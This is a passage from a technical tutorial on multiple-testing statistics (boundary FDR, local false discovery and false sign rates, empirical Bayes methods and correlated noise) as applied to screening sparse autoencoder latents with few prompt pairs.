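A researcher who has conditional p-values but no model of the effects can still limit the error at the edge of the list. The support line procedure of Soloff and colleagues sorts the p-values as BH does, but flags the first k features for the k that minimises

p(k) − ℓk/m

where p(k) is the k-th smallest p-value, p(0) = 0 and ℓ is the tolerated error for the last feature on the list.

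Suppose a screen of 1,000 features gives ten p-values that are practically zero and an eleventh of 0.001. BH at 10% flags the eleventh, because 0.001 is below 0.1 × 11/1,000 = 0.0011. But if nearly all features are null, we expect about one of them to get a p-value that small, and only one feature did besides the ten strong ones, so the eleventh is probably null. Between the tenth and eleventh p-values, the support line procedure compares the one expected null feature with ℓ times the one feature gained, so it leaves the eleventh out at any ℓ below 1.

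*A frequentist local false discovery rate* (Xiang, Soloff and Fithian, 2025) defines the boundary FDR as the probability that the last flagged feature is null. It proves that the support line procedure keeps the boundary FDR at π0ℓ when the tests are independent and the p-values are exact. With BH, the boundary FDR can be far above the FDR. In one simulation by Soloff and colleagues, a quarter of the 64 tests had real effects, and the last feature that BH flagged at an FDR level of 20% was null more than half the time.

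The newest work, *A Local False Discovery Rate Framework for Compound p-values* (Zhu, Barber and Ignatiadis, 2026), combines this idea with p-values that pool information about noise across features. It simulated 2,000 features with five measurements each, 20 of them with real effects. When these effects were about five standard errors, BH had an FDR of 10%, but its last flagged feature was null more than half the time. The support line procedure at 10% kept that probability at 10% and found 79% of the real effects, compared with 3% when it used ordinary t-test p-values.

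The 79% is optimistic for an SAE screen. That simulation computed its p-values from the true list of noise levels, which a researcher would have to estimate, and those levels differed by less than a factor of two. The guarantee is also weaker for such p-values, with a proven bound of 12.5% rather than 10% in this setting, and Zhu and colleagues construct other cases where the boundary FDR is far above its target. *Generalized Boundary FDR Control under Arbitrary Dependence* (2026) extends the criterion from the last flagged feature to the last k and allows any dependence between the tests.

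### Reading an lfdr for a single feature

Software for multiple testing often reports a q-value for each feature, which is the smallest FDR target at which that feature would make the list. Readers can easily mistake it for the probability that the feature is null. In Xiang and colleagues' simulation of 3,000 tests, about half the features with a q-value near 25% were null, while the features with an estimated lfdr near 25% were null about a quarter of the time, matching the estimate.

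A philosophical objection to the lfdr is that a given latent either responds to the property or doesn't, so it is odd to speak of a 6% chance that it is null. Xiang and colleagues answer that the lfdr can be a relative frequency, the share of null features among those with the same test statistic. This interpretation requires a fixed population of features, some of which are null, but no prior.

A relative frequency leaves out whatever else the researcher knows about a latent. If the texts that activate a latent most strongly are all flattering, that latent is a better candidate in a search for flattery than others with the same x and s². In such cases, Xiang and colleagues suggest computing the lfdr within a smaller group of comparable features. For SAE latents, the researcher would have to form the group before seeing the contrast, and the group would have to contain enough latents to fit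 the model.

### Is any effect exactly zero?

So far, we have called a feature null if θ = 0. John Tukey called it "foolish" to ask whether two treatments differ at all, because they always do, however slightly. Yu and Hoff (2018) take up this argument in *Adaptive Sign Error Control* and point out that if no effect is exactly zero, no discovery can be false, so every list, even one drawn at random, has an FDR of zero.

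Tukey's argument applies well to neural networks. Changing a prompt changes activations throughout the model, and a latent's pre-activation is a weighted sum of thousands of them. Its mean difference between conditions would be exactly zero only if these changes cancelled. A latent that never fires in either condition does have θ = 0 after thresholding, but the filter described earlier removes such latents.

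We can see how this affects the results by replacing the exact zeros in the example with tiny effects. Half of the 95% now have θ = 0.1 and the other half have θ = −0.1. The real effects of ±3 and the two noise levels stay the same.

| Feature | lfdr with exact zeros | lfdr with tiny effects | lfsr with tiny effects | Probability that \|θ\| ≤ 0.5 with tiny effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
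| B | 0.26 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.06 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The true lfdr drops to zero for every feature, including A, which almost certainly has no effect worth studying. Yet the data look nearly the same, because the tiny effects raise the average of x² − s² by only 0.01, about one standard error of that average over 16,384 features. A quantity that changes from 0.97 to 0 when the data barely change can't be what the researcher wants to know, and no method can estimate it reliably.

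### The local false sign rate

The lfsr avoids the problem by measuring uncertainty about the effect's sign. It is the smaller of the probabilities that θ ≤ 0 and that θ ≥ 0, which is usually the first when x is positive. It works with or without a spike of exact zeros, but its scale differs between the two cases. With a spike, the lfsr is at least as large as the lfdr, because both probabilities include the chance that θ is exactly zero. In the original example with exact zeros, the lfsr and lfdr are practically equal for all three features. Without a spike, the lfsr can't exceed 0.5, the value at which both signs are equally likely, so A's 0.34 leaves its sign quite uncertain.

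Yu and Hoff control the share of wrong signs over a whole list. Their simpler procedure is BH at twice the tolerated rate. It works because an effect very close to zero gets the right sign half the time by chance, so if a cutoff α lets through about α × m such features, only about half of them are sign errors. BH at 20% therefore keeps the share of wrong signs at or below 10%, as long as no effect is exactly zero and the noise levels are known.

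They also tried fitting a distribution to the effects, which identified the signs of many more features when the fitted shape was right. But the simpler procedure generally did better when 1% of the effects were large and the rest were close to zero, which is more like an SAE screen.

A low lfsr does not imply a large effect. C has a 7% chance of being one of the tiny effects, but its lfsr is only 0.02 because even an effect of 0.1 counts as a success when its sign is right. With enough prompts, a latent that shifts by a thousandth of its usual strength would get an lfsr near zero, which would mislead someone looking for latents to steer with.

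### A null of effects too small to matter

The most direct solution is to choose a size δ below which an effect is of no interest, and to treat everything between −δ and δ as null. Gang and Banerjee (2023), in *Large-Scale Multiple Testing of Composite Null Hypotheses Under Heteroskedasticity*, develop a method called HAMT for such nulls. Its version of the lfdr is

P(−δ ≤ θ ≤ δ | x, σ)

As the table shows, with δ = 0.5 this gives nearly the same values whether the small effects are exactly zero or ±0.1, so the researcher no longer has to decide which is true.

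The calculation has to use x and σ separately because converting to z-values divides θ by σ. The range of ±0.5 becomes ±2 standard errors for a latent with σ = 0.25 and ±0.5 standard errors for one with σ = 1, so no single range of z-values fits both. HAMT also lets the distribution of effects change with σ, as it probably does for raw SAE activations.

However, HAMT assumes that σ is known or well estimated, and four prompt pairs are too few to estimate it well. With MixTwice, the researcher can instead add up the posterior probabilities of all grid values between −δ and δ, rather than taking only the probability at zero. With gg-Mix, the researcher can integrate the fitted bell curves over the same range. Both calculations allow for the error in s², but they still assume that effects and noise are independent.

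The researcher should choose δ using evidence from outside the screen. For example, a steering experiment on a few known latents could show how large a shift has to be before the model's output changes. In raw activation units, a single δ would be tiny for a latent that fires at strength 100 and enormous for one that fires at 0.01. If the researcher has already divided each latent's activations by its usual strength, a δ of 0.1 means a shift of 10% of that strength for every latent.

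### Why the data give only an upper bound on π0

Tiny effects are also the reason the data give only an upper bound on π0, as mentioned earlier. Zheng and colleagues state the condition precisely. With σ = 1 and φ the standard bell curve, there may be a c > 0 such that for every x

c φ(x) ≤ ∫ φ(x − θ) galt(θ) dθ

where galt is the distribution of the real effects and the right-hand side is the density of x that they produce. The share of features that could count as either null or real is then c(1 − π0).

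Suppose that 80% of features are null and that the real effects follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If the noise also has a standard deviation of 1, then c is 0.71 and π0 could be as high as 94%. Using four times as many prompts halves the noise and lowers this upper limit to 89%, and using sixteen times as many lowers it to 85%. So a screen with few prompts can't distinguish a dictionary in which 20% of features respond weakly from one in which about 6% respond strongly enough to notice.

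Xiang, Ignatiadis and McCullagh (2024), in *Interpretation of local false discovery rates under the zero assumption*, prove that no estimator of π0, or of the probability that θ = 0 given the data, is reliably accurate for all symmetric distributions of effects. This is because, after noise blurs the effects, a spike at zero looks almost the same as a very narrow hump around zero. The result holds for any finite number of features, although infinitely many features with known normal noise would in principle determine π0 exactly.

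An estimate of π0 near the upper limit is conservative. It makes the lfdrs too high, so the screen misses some discoveries but doesn't produce false ones.

### What the zero assumption does to an lfdr

Many lfdr programs settle the matter by assuming that every z-value near zero comes from a null feature. This is the zero assumption, and it leads to a simple estimate:

π0 = f(0)/φ(0)

Here f(0) is the fitted density of all z-values, evaluated at zero. In the example above, with noise of 1, the formula gives 94%, which equals the upper limit.

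The assumption that every feature with a z-value near zero is null can't be literally true, since small real effects often produce such z-values too. Xiang and colleagues show that the estimated lfdr is the probability that a feature is "inactive", which is always at least as large as the probability that its effect θ is zero. A feature counts as inactive with weight exp(−θ²/2), where θ is measured in standard errors. The weight is 0.88 for an effect of half a standard error, 0.61 for one and 0.01 for three.

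Once z is known, the weight of an effect of θ standard errors becomes 1/cosh(θz), where cosh is the hyperbolic cosine. At z = 4, an effect of a third of a standard error has a weight of one half. For typical models with a spike at zero and a broad spread of real effects, Xiang and colleagues set the boundary between negligible and real effects at a third to a half of a standard error, for any |z| between 2 and 6.

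One test used 10,000 z-values whose true effects came from a narrow, heavy-tailed distribution with no exact zeros, so the correct probability of θ = 0 was zero for every observation. Three widely used programs, locfdr, fdrtool and qvalue, all gave values far above zero that closely followed the probability of being inactive.

So an lfdr from these programs already has a null that includes negligible effects, but the width of that null depends on the noise rather than on the researcher's choice. Suppose a latent has a true effect of 0.3 and a standard error of 1 with four prompt pairs. The effect is less than a third of a standard error, so it counts mostly as null. With 64 pairs, the standard error is 0.25 and the same effect counts mostly as real. Two screens of the same dictionary can therefore give the same latent very different lfdrs without either being wrong. Within one screen, a noisy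 latent also gets a wider null than a quiet one. Setting δ explicitly avoids both problems.

MixTwice and gg-Mix don't rely on the zero assumption, because they model the real effects explicitly. But MixTwice has no grid values between zero and its first step, and gg-Mix favours a high π0, so in the example with tiny effects both would probably give lfdrs close to those for exact zeros. The safest interpretation of their lfdrs, too, is the probability that an effect is too small for this screen to detect.

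### Confidence intervals for posterior probabilities

An estimated lfsr of 0.02 is uncertain because it depends on a fitted distribution of effects. The usual approach derives a standard error for the lfsr from the random variation in the fit. Ignatiadis and Wager (2020), in *Bias-Aware Confidence Intervals for Empirical Bayes Analysis*, show that this can fail badly because the standard error leaves out the fit's bias.

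Their method adds a correction to an ordinary estimate of the lfsr. The correction is the average of a function Q over all the observed x values. The researcher first specifies a class of plausible effect distributions, and Q is then optimised to balance the variance of the correction against its largest possible bias over that class. The interval is wide enough to account for both the variance and this worst-case bias.

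A simulation with 10,000 observations compared the usual intervals with bias-aware ones at a target coverage of 90%. When the effects formed two separate groups around −1.5 and 1.5, both kinds of interval worked. When 70% of the effects were close to −0.2 and the rest were spread around zero, the usual intervals almost never contained the true value. The bias-aware intervals still reached their target, but they were much wider. Dictionaries with thousands of slightly shifted latents resemble this second case.

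Measuring more features hardly narrows the intervals. For the lfsr, the best possible accuracy improves only with a power of the logarithm of the number of features. Going from 10,000 features to a million raises that logarithm by 50%. The probability that a feature is inactive is much easier to estimate. Xiang and colleagues prove that the error of this estimate can shrink almost as fast as one over the square root of the number of features.

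Ignatiadis and Wager assume that all observations have the same known noise level, so their intervals don't apply directly to a screen with four prompt pairs. Refitting the model to resampled features is a poor substitute because every refit has much the same bias. Computing the lfsr under several plausible distributions of effects is a more useful check, which Ignatiadis and Wager also recommend for their own method. If C's lfsr stays below 0.05 under all of them, the researcher can be fairly confident of the sign of C's effect.

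## How accurate the estimates are with few replicates

An lfsr that stays low under several plausible effect distributions can still be wrong if the model estimates the noise badly, which is a real risk with four prompt pairs. Theory doesn't establish how large the errors are. Seo and colleagues leave a proof that gg-Mix controls the FDR to future work, so the evidence that it does comes from tests. Researchers know which effects are real in simulations, because they created them, but usually not in real experiments.

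Most of these tests had far more replicates than a handful of prompts:

| Test | ν | Prompt pairs with the same ν | True effects known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seo and colleagues, varying ν | 2 to 64 | 3 to 65 | yes |
| Seo and colleagues, varying π0 | 10 | 11 | yes |
| Ignatiadis and Sen, simulations | 2 to 64 | 3 to 65 | yes |
| Lu and Stephens, altered gene data | 2, 6 and 18 | 3, 7 and 19 | yes |
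| Zheng and colleagues, main simulations | 18 | 19 | yes |
| Zhao and Sugasawa, simulations | 10 | 11 | yes |
| Arthritis antibodies | 22 | 23 | no |
| DNA methylation | 4 | 5 | no |
| Leukaemia gene expression | 11 | 12 | no |
| Breast cancer proteins | 28 | 29 | no |
| Myeloma genes with added effects | 18 | 19 | yes |

In each of these comparisons, a competing method's developers chose the settings and ran the tests, so a method's failure in its own developers' tests is more informative than its success there.

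### Simulations of gg-Mix and its rivals

Seo and colleagues simulated screens of 5,000 features, combining three distributions of noise with three distributions of real effects. The variances either followed limma's inverse chi-square curve, all equalled 1, or were 1 for half of the features and 10 for the other half. The real effects had one of these shapes:

- a wide bell curve with a standard deviation of 4
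- a narrow mixture, with two-thirds of the effects from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and one-third from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2
- two separate groups, around −3 and 3

The simulations kept ν at 10 and varied the null proportion from 0.1 to 0.9 in 81 settings. In another 54, they kept the null proportion at 0.8 and varied ν from 2 to 64. Each setting was simulated 200 times with an FDR target of 10%.

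gg-Mix met the target in all of these settings, including those with ν = 2. BH with the nonparametric p-values of Ignatiadis and Sen did too, but it found fewer real effects.

The two-step method (limma followed by ash) did well when its assumptions held. When the effects formed two groups, it underestimated π0, and its FDR was well above the target in most settings. Its FDR was also well above the target at some values of ν, mainly small ones, when half of the features had ten times the variance of the others. With more degrees of freedom, its FDR fell towards 10%, but it still found fewer real effects than gg-Mix.

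MixTwice also exceeded the target when the effects formed two groups, as expected from its single-peak rule. More worryingly, it sometimes failed when its assumptions held. This was clearest with the narrow mixture of effects and equal variances, where MixTwice substantially underestimated π0 whenever at least 70% of the features were null, the range that matters for most screens.

In that setting about 58% of the real effects are smaller than one standard error, so the data barely distinguish them from zeros. MixTwice probably fails because it lacks gg-Mix's penalty favouring a high π0. Underestimating π0 lowers every lfdr in roughly the same proportion. If a method estimates π0 as 0.6 when it is really 0.8, every lfdr is about a quarter too low, and a list with an apparent FDR of 10% has a true FDR of about 13%.

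Zheng and colleagues found MixTwice more reliable. They simulated 1,000 features with 10 samples per group, and MixTwice's estimates of π0 were close to the truth for every shape of effect distribution except a sharply peaked one. They report detailed results only for simulations with a single noise level. They saw similar patterns with two noise levels and with a continuous range, but those simulations still had 18 degrees of freedom (ν = 18).

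In the supplement to gg-Mix, both basic versions of ash, which use s directly, missed the FDR target in most settings at small ν. They came close to it in every setting only at ν = 64, which would take 65 prompt pairs. BH with limma's p-values stayed on target throughout, even with the two noise levels that had made it exceed the target in the simulations of Ignatiadis and Sen. One likely reason is that 20% of the features had real effects instead of 10%, which gives BH more margin below the target.

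gg-Mix gains power partly by learning the shape of the effects. To isolate this, Seo and colleagues gave the nonparametric p-values the true null proportion, so that BH no longer lost power by assuming π0 = 1. gg-Mix still found more, and its lead grew as more of the real effects had the same sign. This is encouraging for a contrast in which most responding latents become more active, because the method can learn that direction from the data.

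However, none of these simulations resembles a search for a dozen latents in a dictionary of 16,384. With 5,000 features and a null proportion of at most 0.9, the simulations always gave gg-Mix at least about 500 real effects from which to estimate their distribution. In the dictionary, the null proportion would be above 0.999. gg-Mix's good results at ν = 2 therefore show that it can work well with very noisy variances when real effects are plentiful, but it may do worse when they are rare.

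### Two, four and ten samples per group

Lu and Stephens used more realistic noise to test the two-step method. They started with gene activity measurements from 119 liver samples and kept the 10,000 most active genes. For each gene, they drew two random groups of samples, which should not differ on average. They then created real effects by deleting some of the gene's sequencing reads from one group. Deleting half the reads, for example, halves the measured activity.

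Besides the FDR, they checked the 95% lower credible bound, a value that the true effect should exceed 95% of the time. Over all features this worked well with four or ten samples per group, where coverage was at least 93%. With two samples it fell to 80% in the worst case. The main failure was among features that the method flagged as having negative effects:

| Samples per group | ν | Wide bell curve | Two groups | Flat top | Near-normal | Sharp peak |
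|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 18 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

For a negative effect, the lower bound limits how large the effect can be. Coverage of 0.23 means that 77% of these effects were larger in magnitude than the bound allowed. For flagged positive effects, the lower bound limits how close to zero the effect can be, and coverage was always at least 95%. The two-step method was therefore too cautious about the size of large effects, and Lu and Stephens suggest that it underestimated how far the tail of the effect distribution extends.

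The design of the simulation may explain part of the failure. To keep power similar across sample sizes, Lu and Stephens made the effects twelve times as large with two samples per group as with ten. In the wide bell-curve scenario, a typical effect with two samples was a change of 32 doublings, or a factor of about four billion. Deleting reads on that scale leaves none, so the measured difference stops growing and no method could recover the effect's nominal size.

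With two samples per group, the two-step method's FDR mostly stayed near its 5% target, though it was slightly too high for the wide bell curve and somewhat too high when the effects formed two groups. But the same scaling made the effects in these screens enormous, and Lu and Stephens had also removed the correlations between genes to create ideal conditions, so the results are limited as evidence that the method controls the FDR.

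The effect size estimates were still much more accurate than the raw differences. Where most features were null, shrinkage reduced the typical error by up to 90%. A researcher with three or four prompt pairs can expect the two-step estimates to be more accurate on average, but shouldn't rely on their upper limits for the strongest latents.

### How much three, four or five pairs can reveal

The method does not cause every failure at small ν. In one simulation by Ignatiadis and Sen, 1,000 of 10,000 features had an effect of exactly 4 and the rest were null. Half of the features had a variance of 1 and the other half had a variance of 10. At ν = 2 and ν = 4, BH made almost no discoveries with any of the p-values they tried, even those computed from the true distribution of variances.

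A few measurements can't rule out the higher variance. A null feature with σ² = 10 has |x| ≥ 4 about 21% of the time. With three prompt pairs, even an s² of almost zero leaves a 9% chance that σ² is 10, so the p-value at x = 4 can't fall below 0.019. To pass BH at 10%, the feature would need a p-value of about 0.011 or lower, even if every real effect passed. With five pairs, the lowest possible p-value at x = 4 is 0.002, but a feature with s² = 1, which is typical of the lower-variance half, still gets 0.012.

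An lfdr can do better here because it also uses the size of the real effects. The next table gives the lfdr at x = 4 for someone who knows both distributions exactly:

| Prompt pairs | lfdr if s² = 1 | Lowest possible lfdr at x = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 11 | 0.004 | 0.003 |

At a 10% target, the averaging rule could flag some features with four or five pairs but practically none with three. With eleven pairs (ν = 10), the problem almost disappears. Success in a simulation with ν = 10 is therefore weak evidence that a method will work in a screen with four pairs. The example is hard because the two noise levels are far apart and equally common. If all features had the same variance, it could be estimated from all of them together, and ν would hardly matter.

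Ignatiadis and Sen also tested how the methods treat features like A, whose s² is suspiciously small. In each of 3,000 simulated screens, they took the null feature with the smallest s² and checked whether its p-value was 0.2 or less, which should happen 20% of the time. The nonparametric p-values were 0.2 or less about that often in nearly every setting where noise was unrelated to which features were null. The t-test's p-values were 0.2 or less far too often. limma's p-values were also too small when there were two noise levels and ν was 8 or more.

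The result depends on the lowest variance that the grid allows. When Ignatiadis and Sen lowered this limit from the 1% quantile of the s² values to their minimum, null features with a tiny s² passed too often in some settings with few degrees of freedom. The overall FDR hardly changed, since one feature in 10,000 has little effect on it. A researcher planning to spend a week on a single latent with an unusually small s² should check how its lfdr changes with the variance limit.

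### When noisier features have larger effects

gg-Mix assumes that effects are independent of σ. In a simulation with ν = 10 degrees of freedom, it exceeded its target because effects grew with σ. Seo and colleagues didn't repeat this simulation with fewer degrees of freedom, where s² would indicate less reliably which features are noisy.

Zhao and Sugasawa compared their joint-density method with simpler rules on 1,000 features, also with ν = 10. They counted a feature as null if its effect was between −1 and 1. In the scenario where larger effects came with more noise, at a 10% target, their method had an FDR of 5.1% and found 35% of the real effects. A rule based on the ordinary t-distribution had an FDR of 23%, and a similar rule using limma's variances had an FDR of 20%. Both rules use a quantity much like a p-value as the probability that a feature is null, without estimating how common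 null features are. We can therefore infer little from their high FDRs about MixTwice or gg-Mix, which Zhao and Sugasawa didn't include.

For fewer replicates, the only evidence comes from p-values. Ignatiadis and Sen's main simulations went down to ν = 2, with real effects that grew in proportion to σ. The false discovery rate stayed on target with the nonparametric p-values. Unlike an lfdr, these p-values need no model of the effects, so the result doesn't carry over to an lfdr.

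### Antibodies in rheumatoid arthritis

The main test of MixTwice on real data is the arthritis comparison mentioned earlier, which had 12 people per group. At a 10% FDR, MixTwice flagged 44 protein fragments, the t version of ash flagged 76, and BH flagged none. Four other standard procedures also flagged none, although one of them estimated that 21% of the fragments differed between the groups.

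Nobody knows which fragments really differ, but Zheng and colleagues checked the list in two ways. One was to compare it with what was already known about the disease. These patients have antibodies against proteins that contain citrulline, a chemically altered form of the amino acid arginine. All 44 fragments contain citrulline next to glycine, a pattern that other studies of the disease had already linked to such antibodies. Citrulline also appears in the typical sequence of the fragments that the two-step method flagged. It does not appear in the typical sequence of the 76 fragments from the t version of ash, so that list, the longest, had the least biological support.

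The other check was to shuffle the 24 group labels at random, which should remove any real effects. MixTwice flagged nothing in 493 of 500 shuffles, one fragment in six shuffles, and two fragments in the remaining shuffle. When every feature is null, every flagged feature is a false discovery, so the FDR is the share of shuffles in which anything was flagged. That share was 7 out of 500, or 1.4%, well below the 10% target. MixTwice therefore rarely flags anything in noise like this, but the check doesn't measure how accurate the lfdr is when real effects and null features are mixed.

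Zheng and colleagues also measured how well the results replicate, but in a different group of patients, who carry an additional kind of antibody and differ much more strongly from healthy people. They compared the original 12 patients and 12 controls with a new cohort of 8 patients and 8 controls. The lists from MixTwice overlapped more between the two cohorts than those from the t version of ash, the two-step method or locfdr. This is good evidence that MixTwice ranks strong signals consistently, but the 44 fragments from the weak comparison have not been tested this way.

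The weak comparison had 22 degrees of freedom, as many as 23 prompt pairs would give, but was still close to the limit of what MixTwice could detect. The fitted distribution contained no effects above 0.037, while the median standard error was 0.10, so most detectable effects must have been in fragments with much less noise than usual. With four people per group, the degrees of freedom would fall to 6 and the standard errors would be about 1.7 times as large. The success with 12 people per group therefore doesn't imply that a handful of prompts would produce a similar list.

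### Different lists from the same data

The immune-cell data come much closer to a small prompt screen. They measure DNA methylation, a chemical marking of DNA, with ν = 4. Seo and colleagues ran four methods on exactly the x and s² values that Ignatiadis and Sen had used, and did the same for two larger experiments. One measured gene activity in cells from 12 leukaemia patients with and without the drug ibrutinib, a paired design like that of matched prompts. The other compared proteins in two subtypes of breast cancer, using a model fitted to 34 tumour samples. The table shows the number of discoveries at an FDR target of 5%, with the t-test and limma counts from Ignatiadis and Sen:

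| Method | Methylation (ν = 4) | Gene expression (ν = 11) | Proteins (ν = 28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-test with BH | 1 | 14 | 74 |
| limma with BH | 627 | 107 | 102 |
| Nonparametric p-values with BH | 969 | 92 | 93 |
| MixTwice | 1,170 | 79 | 233 |
| Two-step | 2,352 | 121 | 313 |
| gg-Mix | 4,337 | 130 | 419 |
| Features tested | 439,918 | 48,100 | 6,763 |

The t-test performs much worse than the other p-values at ν = 4 but almost as well at ν = 28. We would expect this if its weakness comes from the noise level being unknown.

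The disagreement among the four methods that Seo and colleagues ran doesn't follow this pattern. The longest list is 4.5 times as long as the shortest for methylation, 1.6 times for gene expression and 4.5 times for proteins. More replicates make the noise easier to estimate, but the methods still treat the effects differently. limma and the two-step method use the same model of the noise, but the two-step method also models the effects, which raises the methylation count from 627 to 2,352. MixTwice and gg-Mix both let the variances have any distribution, but their counts still differ almost fourfold.

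gg-Mix finds the most sites, either because it detects more real effects or because it underestimates the lfdr, so the counts in the table can't show whether it is the most accurate method. Suppose that the 969 methylation sites found with the nonparametric p-values include 5% false discoveries and every site that really differs. Then there are about 920 real differences, and at least 79% of gg-Mix's 4,337 discoveries are false. If instead only 5% of gg-Mix's discoveries are false, its list contains about 4,120 real differences, and the p-value method missed most of them.

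A good fit to the observed s² values also doesn't show which method is most accurate. The fitted densities of MixTwice, gg-Mix and the nonparametric p-values all matched the histogram of s² well, while limma's curve was slightly off. This supports the first three methods' estimates of the noise, but they still gave 1,170, 4,337 and 969 discoveries, respectively.

For a screen with five prompt pairs, a spread like this is a reason to be cautious about the list from any single method. Latents that several methods flag are safer candidates, because their selection doesn't depend on one model of the effects. The methods can still make the same error if they share an assumption, such as normally distributed differences.

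### Real noise with known effects

To find out which kind of list to trust, Seo and colleagues used data with real noise and known effects. They took measurements of 12,625 genes from 137 patients with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. All the patients had bone lesions, so two groups drawn at random from them should not differ. The team repeatedly drew 20 patients, split them into two groups of 10, and added effects to between 5% and 30% of the genes in one group. Each gene kept its natural variability, which needn't follow a normal distribution.

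At a target of 10%, gg-Mix and the nonparametric p-values controlled the FDR in every setting, and gg-Mix found substantially more of the added effects. The two-step method found the most effects when they formed two groups, but in several of those settings it did so by exceeding the target. MixTwice met the target in most settings, but not when 95% of the genes were null, and it consistently found fewer effects than gg-Mix.

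This is the best evidence that gg-Mix's longer lists can reflect real power. It supports the higher methylation count only indirectly, because ν was 18 instead of 4 and the team chose the added effects, which were fairly large compared with the noise. Even the sparsest setting contained about 630 real effects. Nobody has run the equivalent test on SAE latents with four prompt pairs. That test would require a large pool of similar prompts, random splits into two small groups, and known shifts added to a few latents.

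The myeloma test also kept some of the natural correlation between genes. Seo and colleagues assigned patients to groups separately for each block of 1, 10 or 100 genes, so genes in a block shared the same patients and therefore some of the same errors. The results were nearly identical across block sizes. But even the largest block contained less than 1% of the genes, whereas a prompt screen measures every latent on the same few prompts.

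## Errors shared across features and the checks that reveal them

Correlation within small blocks of features does little harm, which probably explains why block size made almost no difference in the myeloma test. *Solving the Empirical Bayes Normal Means Problem with Correlated Noise* (Sun and Stephens, 2018) gives an extreme example in which features come in pairs with identical errors, but each pair is independent of the others. The histogram of all the z-values still looks like the standard bell curve. Its shape changes only when most features share some of their error with most others, though even weak correlation of this kind can be enough.

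A prompt screen is likely to have this widespread kind of correlation, but gg-Mix and the methods Seo and colleagues compare it with all assume that the features are independent.

### One odd prompt and thousands of features

Suppose that in one of four pairs, the prompt with the user's wrong answer happens to mention money more often than its partner. Many latents that respond to money, prices or currencies then show a difference in that pair. With four new pairs, the chance difference might be in mentions of sport instead.

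For a single latent this is ordinary sampling noise, and the t-test allows for it. But a method that pools the features treats thousands of similar differences as separate observations, even though the same chance event caused them all.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Let each null feature have

z = √ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × e

Here W is a standard normal number shared by all features, e is a separate standard normal number for each feature, and ρ is the correlation between any two features. Over many screens, each z follows the standard bell curve. But a researcher runs only one screen, with one value of W. If ρ = 0.2 and W = 1.5, every null z-score shifts by √0.2 × 1.5 = 0.67, and their standard deviation shrinks from 1 to √0.8 = 0.89. A W at least this far from zero occurs in about 13% of screens.

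The next table shows how many of 16,384 null features would pass two p-value cutoffs if the noise levels were known:

| Shared error | Centre of null z-scores | Spread | p ≤ 0.05 | p ≤ 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (ρ = 0) | 0 | 1 | 819 | 16 |
| ρ = 0.2, W = 0 | 0 | 0.89 | 466 | 4 |
| ρ = 0.2, W = 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 1,251 | 28 |
| ρ = 0.2, W = 2 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1,925 | 61 |

Averaged over all values of W, the counts are again 819 and 16. The p-values are right on average but can be far off in any one screen.

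The damage to an lfdr can be much worse. When thousands of z-scores centre on 0.67, a model that assumes independent noise can only fit the shift as real effects. If the model can place effects anywhere, the best fit gives every feature an effect of about 0.67 standard errors. If it has to centre the effects on zero, it gives them a standard deviation of about 0.5 standard errors. Both fits treat most null features as having small real effects, so the estimate of π0 is far too low and the lfdr is low almost everywhere. The lfsr is more reliable in the second case, where a feature with z = 3 still has an lfsr of 0.09. In the first case it fails too, because the model estimates that every effect is positive.

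Adding features doesn't remove the shared shift. The average of M null z-scores has variance ρ + (1 − ρ)/M, which at ρ = 0.2 is 0.20005 for 16,384 features and 0.2000008 for a million. A wider dictionary locates the centre of the histogram more precisely but doesn't bring it closer to zero. Adding prompts helps because chance errors from different prompts partly cancel. The shift stays about as large in standard errors, but the standard errors shrink, so real effects stand out more clearly.

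Errors in the estimated noise levels are also correlated across features. If the differences are normal and any two features have a correlation of 0.2, their s² values have a correlation of 0.04. With four pairs, the average of s²/σ² over the whole dictionary is then typically off by about 16%, compared with 0.6% for independent features. The fitted h is therefore less accurate than it would be with the same number of independent features.

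In a real dictionary, an odd prompt raises some latents and lowers others. If half of the null features move up by 0.67 and half move down, the centre stays at zero and the overall spread grows to 1.12. The resulting distribution looks even more like a mixture of null features and small real effects.

### Why a confound is a different problem

A confound is something other than the property under study that differs systematically between the two conditions, such as length or topic. The difference that a latent shows in one pair has four parts:

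difference = b + c + a × w + e

Here b is the effect of the property and c is the effect of the confound, both averaged over pairs. The term w is the accidental difference in this pair that affects many latents, a is how strongly this latent responds to it, and e is the latent's own noise. Over many pairs, w and e average out, but c does not. For example, if every prompt with the property is ten tokens longer than its partner, adding a thousand more such pairs will not remove the effect of length.

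We defined the true effect θ as b + c, so a latent that responds only to length counts as a correct discovery. Adding prompts makes the evidence for such a latent look stronger, because the standard error shrinks while c stays the same. The main remedy is to match the pairs more closely on length. If the length gap varies between pairs, a regression can also separate its effect from the property's, but this uses another degree of freedom, leaving two when there are four pairs.

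### Estimating the null from the data

Efron, in *Large-Scale Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing*, proposed replacing the standard bell curve for null features with one fitted to the data, called the empirical null. It has its own centre δ0 and spread σ0. Under the zero assumption described earlier, the log of the density near zero is roughly a parabola:

log f(z) ≈ constant + (δ0/σ0²) z − z²/(2σ0²)

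A parabola fitted to the log of the smoothed histogram near zero therefore gives δ0 and σ0, and its height gives π0. In the worked example, the fit would give a centre of 0.67 and a spread of 0.89. A feature with z = 3 would then be 2.6 spreads from the centre, and its p-value would rise from 0.003 to 0.009. A feature with z = −3 would be 4.1 spreads away, and its p-value would fall to 0.00004.

The choice of null can greatly change the number of discoveries. Efron applied BH at 10% to two gene studies. The first compared seven breast cancer patients who had a BRCA1 mutation with eight who had a BRCA2 mutation. The standard null gave 107 discoveries and the empirical null gave none. The second compared four men with HIV and four without it. Its histogram of z-values was narrower than the standard null, with a spread of about 0.75 instead of 1, and switching to the empirical null raised the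 count from 22 to 180.

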